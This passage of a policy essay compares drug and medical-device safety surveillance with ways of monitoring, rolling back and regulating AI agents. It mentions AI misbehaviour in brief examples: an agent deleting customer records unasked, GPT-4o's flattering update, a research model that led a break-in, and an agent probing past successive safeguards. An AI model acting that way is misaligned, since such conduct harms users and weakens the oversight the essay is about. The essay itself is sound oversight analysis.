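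| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of collapsed lungs |

A planned change can lose its exemption if the maker doesn't test it as promised, as in the ventilator example. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. The FDA has also proposed change plans for medical devices in general, including those without AI.

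These plans suit a device with one job, but they are harder to write for a device built on a language model, because its maker may not control the model. A hospital software company, for example, can't specify in advance what another company's next model will do. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists the unknown effect of changes in the underlying model among the problems for regulators.

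Ong and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep". Many AI devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. Over several rounds, small differences can add up to a product very unlike the one the FDA first reviewed closely. The law on change plans limits this by requiring makers to compare a new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the predicate's own plan. But once the FDA clears the changed version in a later application, that version can become a predicate too.

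### Drift without an update

A device's performance can change even when its software doesn't. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes: covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, and concept drift, where the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer changes. A shop's refund agent faces covariate shift if it starts to receive more requests in Spanish. It faces concept drift if the shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, because the same request may then have a different correct answer.

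Suppose a tool reads scans correctly for 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. If older patients make up 20% of cases, its overall accuracy is 92%. If their share rises to 60%, its accuracy falls to 86%, even though the tool hasn't changed.

A hospital can spot covariate shift by comparing recent patients with those in the original test data, before it knows whether the tool was right. It needs confirmed diagnoses to detect concept drift. Analysts can then track the share of true cases the tool finds, how often it raises a false alarm, and its calibration, meaning whether its stated probabilities match what happens. They should do this separately for each patient group.

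Babic and colleagues describe a tool that gives 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. If the tool were well calibrated, the number with the disease would fall between 72 and 88 about 95% of the time, so something is clearly wrong. But no single result reveals the fault, because even a well-calibrated tool would give an 80% chance to some patients who turn out not to have the disease.

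Written outputs are harder to check. Ong and colleagues note that long answers need human evaluators, which makes drift detection difficult to automate. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA contract to test whether a "jury" of language models can evaluate AI-written radiology reports across a million exams. A similar jury could grade agents' transcripts, but people would still need to check a sample because models with similar training may miss the same errors.

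### What the device reports show

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two kinds of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this contradicts their own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories account for only 82%. The concentration doesn't show that these products are unsafe, because MAUDE has no figures on use and the manufacturers may report more diligently than others.

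Most AI medical devices have no safety reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Only 52 (about 6%) had a MAUDE report. Even after adding safety notices from 18 European countries, the study found no report or notice for 826 devices (91%). Some of these devices may be safe or little used, and the search may have missed some reports because it relied on device and manufacturer names. But 43 of the 903 devices had been recalled, and about half of those (22) had no report or notice in either source.

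Ren and colleagues also looked for features that predict a recall. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Devices with reported usage problems, where people didn't use the device as its maker expected, had a recall rate about 3.3 times as high as those without, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.97 to 10.7). The study recorded whether a problem had ever appeared but not when, so some of the reports may have come after the recall.

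About 91% of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied described malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. That category misses many wrong outputs, because a tool that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease may be working as intended. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it without considering that a malfunction. Users may also misread a correct result, for example because the software reports log odds instead of a percentage.

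The forms are also often incomplete. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% didn't include whether a health professional had reported it. Location matters because the same tool may work well in one hospital and badly in another. The FDA recognises part of the wider problem, since it asks makers with change plans how they will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events.

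Agents will fail silently in the same way. If a refund agent wrongly refuses 4% of requests, its logs may record every refusal as a completed task. A form for reporting malfunctions would not capture this problem, but a weekly check of 200 randomly chosen refusals probably would.

### Monitoring AI devices in 2026

The number of FDA-authorised AI devices has grown quickly. Babic and colleagues counted 950 by August 2024. Yesil (2026), a doctor, puts the number at more than 1,600 in December 2026 in the blog post *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*.

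On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a health care safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to Yesil, a group of American hospitals will take part, and ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so there are no results yet. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work in November without giving a contract value or timetable.

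ECRI also collects individual reports, and in August it expanded its problem reporting network to cover AI errors and malfunctions (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). It makes sense to use these reports alongside performance data, which can reveal a tool that is slightly wrong for thousands of patients, because a report can describe a single bizarre failure that an average would hide.

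The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House in January 2025, could make it harder to monitor products that change after approval. It would let an AI system prescribe medicines if the FDA authorised the system and the state allowed it. Such a system would be much closer to an agent than software that reads scans for a doctor is.

Since 2024, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has run AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and officials try out ways to regulate AI devices. One of its first projects tested a service that monitors hospital AI for drift. Yesil's site also reports that draft British guidance would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption. A trial period gives hospitals time to collect evidence before they depend on a tool.

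### Monitor every device or only the risky ones

Babic and colleagues favour general monitoring, in which the maker of every AI device would tell the FDA each quarter about significant changes to the device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. The main argument for covering every device is that nobody knows in advance which ones will go wrong.

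*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes concentrating surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of meaningful harm. It argues that the FDA lacks the staff for much more surveillance, and that expensive monitoring would favour rich hospitals over poor ones. Devices that adapt to new data would undergo their original tests again, at increasing intervals as long as the results stayed stable. Devices whose design makes them unpredictable would have their performance in hospitals monitored continuously. Hospitals that use the same device would compare results through a voluntary shared registry.

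The cost argument is strong, but Coleman and Pencina define "unpredictable" too narrowly, as giving different outputs for identical inputs. That excludes a simple formula, which always gives the same output for the same patient but can become wrong as patients or treatments change. Repeating the original tests wouldn't reveal this because the test patients stay the same, although Coleman and Pencina do allow hospitals to add newer data.

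If regulators closely monitored only unpredictable agents, they would exclude few, because language models often respond differently to the same request. They would have to select by possible harm instead. A reasonable compromise is to require a basic record of version changes and usage from every developer, and to regularly audit only the agents that can spend money, delete data or affect someone's health.

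### When an agent becomes a new product

The FDA's approach to device changes depends on purpose and risk, and the same approach would work for agents with a defined job. The table shows how a change plan might treat common updates.

| Change | Status | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording in the instructions | Same product | A fixed set of ordinary and risky tasks |
| New version of the same model | Same product if the plan covers it and it passes | The whole agent, against its original and latest versions |
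| New tool that can only read data | Same product if the plan names the tool | Tasks that use it, and attempts to make the agent leak data |
| Power to pay, delete or send messages | New product | The whole agent, especially the new power |
| A different developer's model | New product | The whole agent |
| No more human approval before risky actions | New product | The whole agent, without the approval step |
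| A new job or kind of user | New product | Tasks typical of that job or user |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Deleting the sentence "ask before you delete any records" changes only one line of an agent's instructions but removes a safeguard. The plan should therefore also set limits on behaviour. If an update that looked minor causes more unauthorised deletions than the limit allows, the developer should withhold it.

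Testing only the changed part is not enough. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends testing the whole system when safety depends on how its parts work together. In the furniture shop, a new model might do better on every general test but take "clear out the old test accounts" more literally than the old one.

Tests should also look for abilities that nobody planned. In the FDA's intensive care example, the maker retrains its model to detect crises better and notices that the model can now predict them. The maker needs a new review before advertising that ability. An agent may use a new ability whether or not its developer advertises it, so a regulator can't wait for a marketing claim to trigger a review.

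Much of this testing can be automatic, so a developer could repeat it every week. It is harder to deal with changes when several companies can change the same agent. If the developer of the underlying model updates the model without notice, the software company's tests no longer apply to what its customers are using. Model developers should give each version a distinct name and keep the old one available until their business customers have tested its replacement.

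### Pooling and splitting versions

Suppose an agent gets a new version every week, and each version runs 300,000 tasks. The normal rate is 10 wrongful deletions per million tasks, so analysts expect three a week. The first nine versions cause 27 deletions in total, as expected. The tenth has a new fault and causes nine. This example uses the same statistic as MaxSPRT.

| Data | Expected | Observed | Statistic |
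|---|---|---|---|
| All ten versions together | 30 | 36 | 0.56 |
| Tenth version alone | 3 | 9 | 3.89 |

Pooling the results hides the fault because nine normal weeks dilute one bad week. The tenth version's results alone would raise an alarm under a monitoring plan with a limit of 20 expected deletions and a threshold of 3.63.

Splitting also has a drawback, because each separate test adds a chance of a false alarm. If analysts test ten harmless versions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. With a new version every week, it reaches 93% after a year. As with weekly checks, a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real faults.

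Agents that run fewer tasks produce too little data to split by version. If each version runs only 30,000 tasks, analysts expect 0.3 deletions a week. A fault that triples the rate raises this to 0.9, which still leaves a 41% chance that the faulty version causes no deletions before it is replaced.

Partial pooling is a compromise that uses shrinkage, as in disproportionality analysis, to pull each version's result towards the normal rate. If analysts add 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number, the tenth version's estimated rate is 2.7 times normal, rather than the raw 3. If past versions had all behaved alike, analysts might add 5 to both, and the estimate would drop to 1.75. Heavy shrinkage prevents false alarms but delays the discovery of a real fault, so analysts should not pool across a change that creates a new product.

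They can also pool data across companies instead of across time. If ten small agents switch to the same model in the same week, and each runs 30,000 tasks, together they supply the 300,000 tasks that one agent lacked. A fault in the shared model should then appear in the combined data. To make this possible, every incident report and usage count should record the model, instructions, tools and permissions separately, because a single version number for the whole agent wouldn't show which agents share a part.

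## What regulators do once a harm is suspected

A drug regulator that suspects a harm usually begins with a study or a new warning and takes harsher steps if the evidence of harm gets stronger, but it seldom bans the drug. AI developers can take similar steps with agents, within hours if the model runs on their own computers. But few authorities can force a developer to act, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

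### From a new study to a ban

In the United States, the steps run roughly as follows, from mildest to most severe.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Further study | Signs of a serious risk that existing data can't settle | FDA |
| Letter to doctors | New safety information that doctors need quickly | Manufacturer, often at the FDA's request |
| New warning on the label | Reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm | Manufacturer or FDA |
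| Boxed warning at the top of the label | A risk of death or serious injury, ordinarily shown in patients | FDA |
| Restricted distribution | Benefits that outweigh the risks only with extra safeguards | FDA |
| Immediate suspension | An imminent hazard to public health | Health secretary |
| Withdrawal of approval | Evidence that the drug is unsafe in its approved use | FDA, after offering the manufacturer a hearing |

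Under the FDA's labelling rules, an ordinary warning requires reasonable evidence of a causal link, but not definite proof. A manufacturer can add a warning at once and get the FDA's approval afterwards. A 2007 law also allowed the FDA to order a label change. Before that it had to negotiate, which is partly why rofecoxib's heart warning took almost two years to reach the label. The same law is one of four legal authorities under which the FDA can require more studies of a drug already on sale, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

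Thalidomide is the best-known example of restricted distribution. It returned to the American market in 1998 as a treatment for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests.

Officials rarely use their most severe powers. The US health secretary appears to have suspended a drug as an imminent hazard only once, in 1977, when the drug was phenformin, a diabetes treatment. Formal withdrawal is slow if the manufacturer resists. In October 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a trial found no benefit, but it stayed on sale until April 2023. Most companies withdraw a dangerous drug themselves before a hearing. For medicines with an EU-wide licence, the European Medicines Agency's committees assess the evidence and the European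 Commission decides.

Recalls are much more common than withdrawals. Balendran and colleagues cite an average of more than 1,300 drug recalls a year. A recall removes or corrects a product that breaks the law, such as a contaminated batch, but the drug itself usually stays on the market.

### How often regulators act, and how late

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted three kinds of action: safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications, which are the FDA's public alerts. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the medicines (32%) had at least one action, and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 actions were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications.

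Downing and colleagues found that the rate of safety actions was almost four times as high for psychiatric medicines as for others, and 2.2 times as high for medicines with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence such as shrinking tumours. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such cancer drugs (69%) had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But it also counted ordinary label warnings, and at most 12 of the 52 had an action of the kinds that Downing and colleagues counted.

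Boxed warnings often follow milder ones. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* counted 19 new boxed warnings on antibody drugs, and only five concerned a harm that the label had not already mentioned. When an ordinary warning came first, the boxed warning followed a median of 3.6 years later.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) is the fullest record of withdrawals. The products were withdrawn in at least one country, almost all between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals. For 330 products (71%), the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports or something similarly weak. Randomised trials supported 27 withdrawals, and systematic reviews supported six. Regulators have come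 to rely less on case reports, which supported 85% of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s but 35% among the 26 withdrawn drugs launched since 2000.

The median delay between the first published report of a harm and the drug's first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Part of that improvement probably comes from missing data, because a drug launched in 2000 could appear in the study only if it was withdrawn within about 14 years, which excludes the slowest cases. Harms discovered sooner after launch didn't lead to faster withdrawals, so earlier detection alone would not have fixed the delay.

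Not all of the delay should be counted as a failure, because the study covers only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. It can't show how many others had equally alarming early reports and turned out to be safe. Still, the differences between countries are hard to defend. Only 43 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in only one country each, and African countries withdrew fewer products than countries elsewhere.

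### RotaShield

Officials can act quickly on a few reports, as they did with RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials of this and similar vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the manufacturer listed intussusception on the label. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that a search term for it was also added to VAERS, the vaccine reporting system.

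RotaShield received its licence on 31 August 1998. By 2 June 1999, VAERS had received ten reports of intussusception after the vaccine, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the previous eight years, VAERS had received four such reports for all other vaccines combined. The RotaShield total reached 15 in early July.

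CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the notice that suspended the vaccine, compared the reports with coincidence. Infants in New York had 51 cases per 100,000 a year before the vaccine, and American infants had received about 1.5 million doses. In the week after a dose, chance alone would therefore produce about

1,500,000 × (51 / 100,000) / 52 ≈ 15 cases.

VAERS held only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, fewer than the 15 expected by chance. The CDC later estimated that VAERS had missed about half of the cases, which would bring the true number to 22. Even 22 cases would fall well short of the threshold for a MaxSPRT alarm.

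Other evidence made officials more concerned. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 fell ill after their first dose. At Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health organisation that was already studying the vaccine, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among unvaccinated children. Minnesota's rate for the same week was 292. Kaiser's age-adjusted estimate was a 5.7-fold risk, but there were so few cases that the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50.

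On 16 July, about six weeks after the tenth report, the CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November. It said that the data suggested a causal link but did not establish one. Waiting would do little harm, because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive within months. Those data showed that vaccinated infants were 30 to 37 times as likely as unvaccinated infants to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* records that an expert committee withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine in October and that the manufacturer voluntarily took it off the market. No infant vaccinated after 16 July developed intussusception because of the vaccine.

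The permanent withdrawal is harder to judge than the pause. The vaccine caused one extra case of intussusception for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. In the United States, where rotavirus killed about 20 to 40 children a year, that risk outweighed the benefit. Worldwide, the virus killed about 600,000 young children a year, or roughly one for every 200 births, so in poor countries the vaccine would probably have prevented many more deaths than it caused. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* notes that the withdrawal delayed efforts to control the disease worldwide. The vaccines that replaced RotaShield carry the same risk at a lower rate in some countries, with one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that some 45 countries had introduced them anyway.

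### Taking back a warning

Regulators can also decide that a warning is too strong. Oestrogen relieves hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, reported serious harms from hormone treatment, and the FDA changed the labels for the whole class of drugs in January 2003, according to CancerNetwork. The women in the trial took pills and were 63 on average, much older than most women who start treatment.

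An expert panel that met in July 2025 recommended removing the boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause, and the FDA announced a plan to do so that November (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*). The agency changed the labels of six products in February 2026 and of three estradiol patches on 30 October. The changes removed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings. Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information (EconoTimes, 2026, *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*). The plan kept a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body, so the many headlines about "removing the boxed warning" overstate the change.

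An excessive warning can harm people by putting them off a useful treatment. In its February announcement, the FDA cited randomised studies in which women who started treatment within ten years of menopause had fewer fractures and lower death rates. The agency also estimated that only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription in 2020.

How the FDA made the change was less convincing. EconoTimes, citing *The Guardian*, reports that the agency convened no advisory committee for the October decision and that officials said they could provide the supporting evidence later. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, warned that broad label changes could make harms less visible to women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers. Regulators should revise a warning if it came from a trial of rather different patients, but they should publish their reasons at the same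 time so that doctors can tell whether the science has changed or only the people in charge.

### Whether warnings change prescribing

Use of hormone treatment fell sharply in the early 2000s. HHS (2025), the US health department, attributes the fall to the boxed warnings, but this is hard to establish because the trial's results were front-page news months before the labels changed. Publicity also makes it hard to tell how much the new labels contributed to the rise in 2026. Manufacturers now make twice as many patches as a year earlier, and Urology Times (2026) reports that the FDA attributes part of the extra demand to the new labels, but officials had also promoted hormone treatment at a press conference and in news releases.

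A warning that gets little publicity may achieve almost nothing. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the label of cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines. Researchers led by Walter Smalley examined prescriptions at three sites. In the year before the change, 26%, 30% and 60% of users had a condition or another prescription that made cisapride unsafe for them. In the year after, 24%, 28% and 58% did. The manufacturer ended ordinary sales in 2000.

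Other warnings have had large effects that regulators didn't intend. After the FDA warned in 2003 and 2004 that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, researchers led by Christine Lu found that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by about 31% relative to the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22% in the same group, though suicide deaths didn't change. Critics objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, but some depressed teenagers probably went without treatment that would have helped.

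The difference between the cases makes sense, because a busy doctor can easily remember "This drug may be dangerous for teenagers" but has to check each patient against a long list of unsafe combinations. A warning about an agent would usually involve a combination of conditions too, for example "may delete too much if the request is vague and the database has no backup".

### The same steps for an agent

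Software can enforce a limit directly, while a drug label works only if someone reads and follows it. The table shows how each medical step applies to the agent that deleted the furniture shop's customer database.

| Medicine | Agent | For the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Further study | Log search and re-runs | Look for other mass deletions that nobody requested |
| Letter to doctors | Notice to deployers | Tell every shop that uses the agent |
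| New warning on the label | Revised documentation | List mass deletion as a known failure |
| Ban on use in some patients | Narrower permissions | Block deletion of more than ten records |
| Boxed warning | Required human approval | Ask the owner to confirm each deletion |
| Restricted distribution | Limited access | Allow deletion only in shops with tested backups |
| Suspension | Rollback | Return every shop to the previous version |
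| Withdrawal | Shutdown | Switch the agent off |

Revised documentation needs a sensible way to state how often a failure occurs. European drug information calls a side effect "very common" if it affects at least 1 in 10 users and "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. For agents, the label depends heavily on whether failures are counted per task or per user over a year. At 10 wrongful deletions per million tasks, the failure is very rare per task. But a shop that runs 1,000 tasks a month has about an 11% chance of at least one wrongful deletion in a year, so the failure is very common by the yearly measure, which is the one a shop owner needs.

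Human approval prevents harm only if the person reads the request. Someone who has to confirm 200 steps a day will soon click "yes" without looking, so developers should reserve approval for a few dangerous actions. A cap on deletions works without anyone reviewing requests, but it also blocks the occasional customer who wants to delete 5,000 old accounts.

How much evidence a step needs should depend on what it costs, as it did with RotaShield. In the earlier example, the faulty tenth version caused nine deletions in a week when analysts expected three. If the fault is real and each deletion costs a customer $20,000, the six extra deletions cost $120,000 a week. Suppose a rollback costs customers $6,000 a week in lost improvements, human approval $18,000 in staff time, and a shutdown $900,000 in lost work. If each step prevents all the extra deletions, the rollback is worthwhile when there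 is more than a 5% chance that the fault is real, and human approval when there is more than a 15% chance. The shutdown isn't worthwhile even if the fault is certain. These figures are invented, but the order is probably typical, so developers should roll back on weak evidence and shut down only for something much worse than lost records.

### OpenAI's April 2025 rollback

A developer can withdraw a model update within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, too flattering to users. By its own account, OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It was responding to complaints on social media, without any formal reporting system.

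Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had also said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests and a small user trial looked good, and the company had no specific test for flattery. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision. Its tests had measured whether users liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery.

The rollback was much faster than the suspension of RotaShield, but it was an easier case. Anyone could reproduce the fault in a minute, and the previous version was ready to use. OpenAI also judged the evidence, chose the remedy and decided when the problem was over, with no outside check on any of these decisions.

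Dai and colleagues sketch a more formal arrangement for ChatGPT, in which users would submit transcripts and comments. If these reports showed that a new model was dangerously flattering on a wide scale, OpenAI would restore the previous version and investigate why its own tests had missed the fault. Publishing such a rule in advance would make a developer more likely to act on less conspicuous faults.

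### Where agents are easier to correct, and where they aren't

Thousands of doctors had to receive and follow the CDC's advice on RotaShield. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for every customer at once, or for one country or one type of task, and can reverse the change the next day if the suspicion proves wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model that had led the attack.

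A rollback has its own risks. The older version may lack a security fix, or customers may have built software that works only with the new one. A rollback also does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending money or publishing a password.

Customers may also depend on the agent. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A business that has handed its invoices to an agent may no longer have staff who can do the work. Balendran and colleagues warn that switching off a faulty system in a hospital without trying to correct it can disrupt the work built around it. Unless the danger is immediate, a shutdown order should therefore give customers time to arrange a substitute.

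The FDA can narrow a drug's approved use, for example to exclude patients with heart disease, but general-purpose agents have no approved use to narrow. Regulators would have to restrict what agents can do instead, for example by banning payments above $500 without approval, whatever the task.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest to correct. A drug recall works partly because patients use up their pills and the rest expire, but model weights don't run out or expire. A hosting site can delete its copy to stop new downloads from that site, but every existing copy will still work. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its downloadable models remained available. Regulators can still warn users, ask the developer for a corrected version, or order businesses in their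 own country to stop using the old one, though people who use the model to commit crimes will ignore these measures.

### Who can force a change

The European Commission has the broadest powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. The Commission doesn't appear to have ordered any model off the market.

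National authorities in the EU can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall AI systems that break the AI Act and endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. However, most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or later. Regulators can already act under older laws. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the service returned four weeks later after OpenAI made changes, including better privacy notices and age checks. This is a useful precedent for suspending a service and setting clear conditions for its return, although it concerned personal data rather than harmful actions.

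American regulators have narrower powers. The FDA can order a recall of an AI medical device that is likely to cause serious injury or death, but it has no authority over an AI agent that handles a shop's refunds. In the week of the estradiol decision, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that a senator had released a draft bill to give the agency new powers over AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2023 it obtained a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance. California, New York and Illinois enforce their frontier AI laws mainly through civil penalties.

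A state can also ask a judge for an order, but a lawsuit may take months or years. No American agency appears to have a general power to suspend an AI agent immediately, the way the health secretary can suspend a drug. If a hosted agent started emptying bank accounts, its developer would mostly determine how quickly it stopped.

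## Where the medical model runs out

Drug surveillance works because a medicine usually harms one patient at a time, and most of those patients survive. A pill also acts the same way at home as in a trial, it mainly affects the person who swallows it, and nobody steers it towards a victim. Each of these assumptions can fail for agents. Reports from the field may then come too late or miss the harm altogether, so tests before release have to catch more of it.

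### Rare catastrophes

Suppose regulators heard about 6% of the serious events that agents caused, the median rate for drug reactions. Three reports would then imply about

3 / 0.06 = 50 events.

Fifty rashes are tolerable if they reveal that a drug causes rashes, but nobody would accept fifty failures of a regional power grid to learn what causes them. The estimate of fifty is also very imprecise. Even if exactly 6% of events were reported, three reports would be consistent with anywhere from about 10 to 146 events, and the chance of receiving even one report would not pass 50% until the twelfth event.

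People would notice a blackout without a reporting system, but engineers might take months to find an agent's part in it. Even full reporting wouldn't solve the problem, because regulators would still have to wait for blackouts to happen. If they applied the rule of three to years instead of patients, two years without a catastrophe would show only that the rate is probably below 1.5 a year. They would need 300 years without a catastrophe to lower that bound to one a century.

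Some industries calculate such risks instead of counting disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, cites the American limit for commercial space launches, which caps expected casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast at 0.0001. Engineers can calculate expected casualties because they understand how rockets fail. According to the proposal, such precision is unlikely for advanced AI, which has a short history and poorly understood behaviour.

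### Near misses as early evidence

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and the staff isolated the valve in time. Eighteen months later, the same valve failure and operator mistake partly melted the core at Three Mile Island, where the operators had never heard about the first event.

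The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme in 1979 to find such warnings. According to NRC documents, staff take a real event and map its failures onto accident sequences in a risk model. They then calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and the NRC calls it "significant" at one in a thousand. A small team can manage the work. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 event reports for the year, of which staff screened out 141 and analysed 24.

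The same sum is possible for an agent. Suppose an agent that maintains software for a power company sends a dangerous command. The permission check fails, the human reviewer approves it, and only an automatic filter stops it. If the filter misses 1 in 50 such commands, and operators fail to recover from 1 in 20 of those it misses, the chance that this near miss would have become a blackout was

1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000.

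Four such near misses a year would imply one blackout every 250 years.

That reassuring figure holds only if the filter fails independently of the other safeguards. An agent that has already got past two safeguards may be looking for a way past the third, whereas cooling water doesn't look for a way past a valve. If that raises the filter's miss rate to 1 in 2, the chance of a near miss becoming a blackout rises to 1 in 40, and four near misses a year would mean a blackout every ten years on average. Regulators would therefore need to know how each safeguard performs against an agent trying to defeat it, which they can learn only from tests.

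There is no reliable fixed ratio of near misses to disasters. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, cites Herbert Heinrich's figure of 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for each major injury, but notes that this "law" was only an estimate. Small and large accidents may also have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as evidence that its refineries were safe. Similarly, if agents booked fewer wrong flights, that would not be evidence that they had become less likely to attack a power grid.

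Near misses are also hard to collect. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* notes that workload, fear and workplace culture suppress reports of near misses more than reports of actual harm. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed 2,200 operating room nurses in China. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, only 478 had formally reported one. The nurses gave their numbers in ranges, and the midpoints suggest that they reported roughly one in five of the near misses they saw. Agents' logs could capture a larger share if the safeguards record every attempt they block.

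Near misses are worth collecting because they can reveal a dangerous sequence of events before it causes a disaster, but they can't show that a sequence nobody has seen is impossible.

### A million copies of one model

Suppose each of a million copies of an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, as patients' bad reactions to a drug mostly are, about 100 copies will fail each year, and the total will almost always be between 70 and 130. Regulators would soon have plenty of cases to study.

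Suppose all the copies share a fault, and the condition that triggers it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising in any year. The average is still 100 failures a year, but all million would occur together in about one year in 10,000, with none in the other years. Ten years without a failure would count as only ten observations of whether the trigger arises, even though they contain ten million years of use.

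Statisticians have a formula for the milder case, in which the copies' failures are only slightly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies, then n copies give about as much information about the average failure rate as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a million copies and a correlation of just 0.01, that comes to about 100. Adding more copies barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

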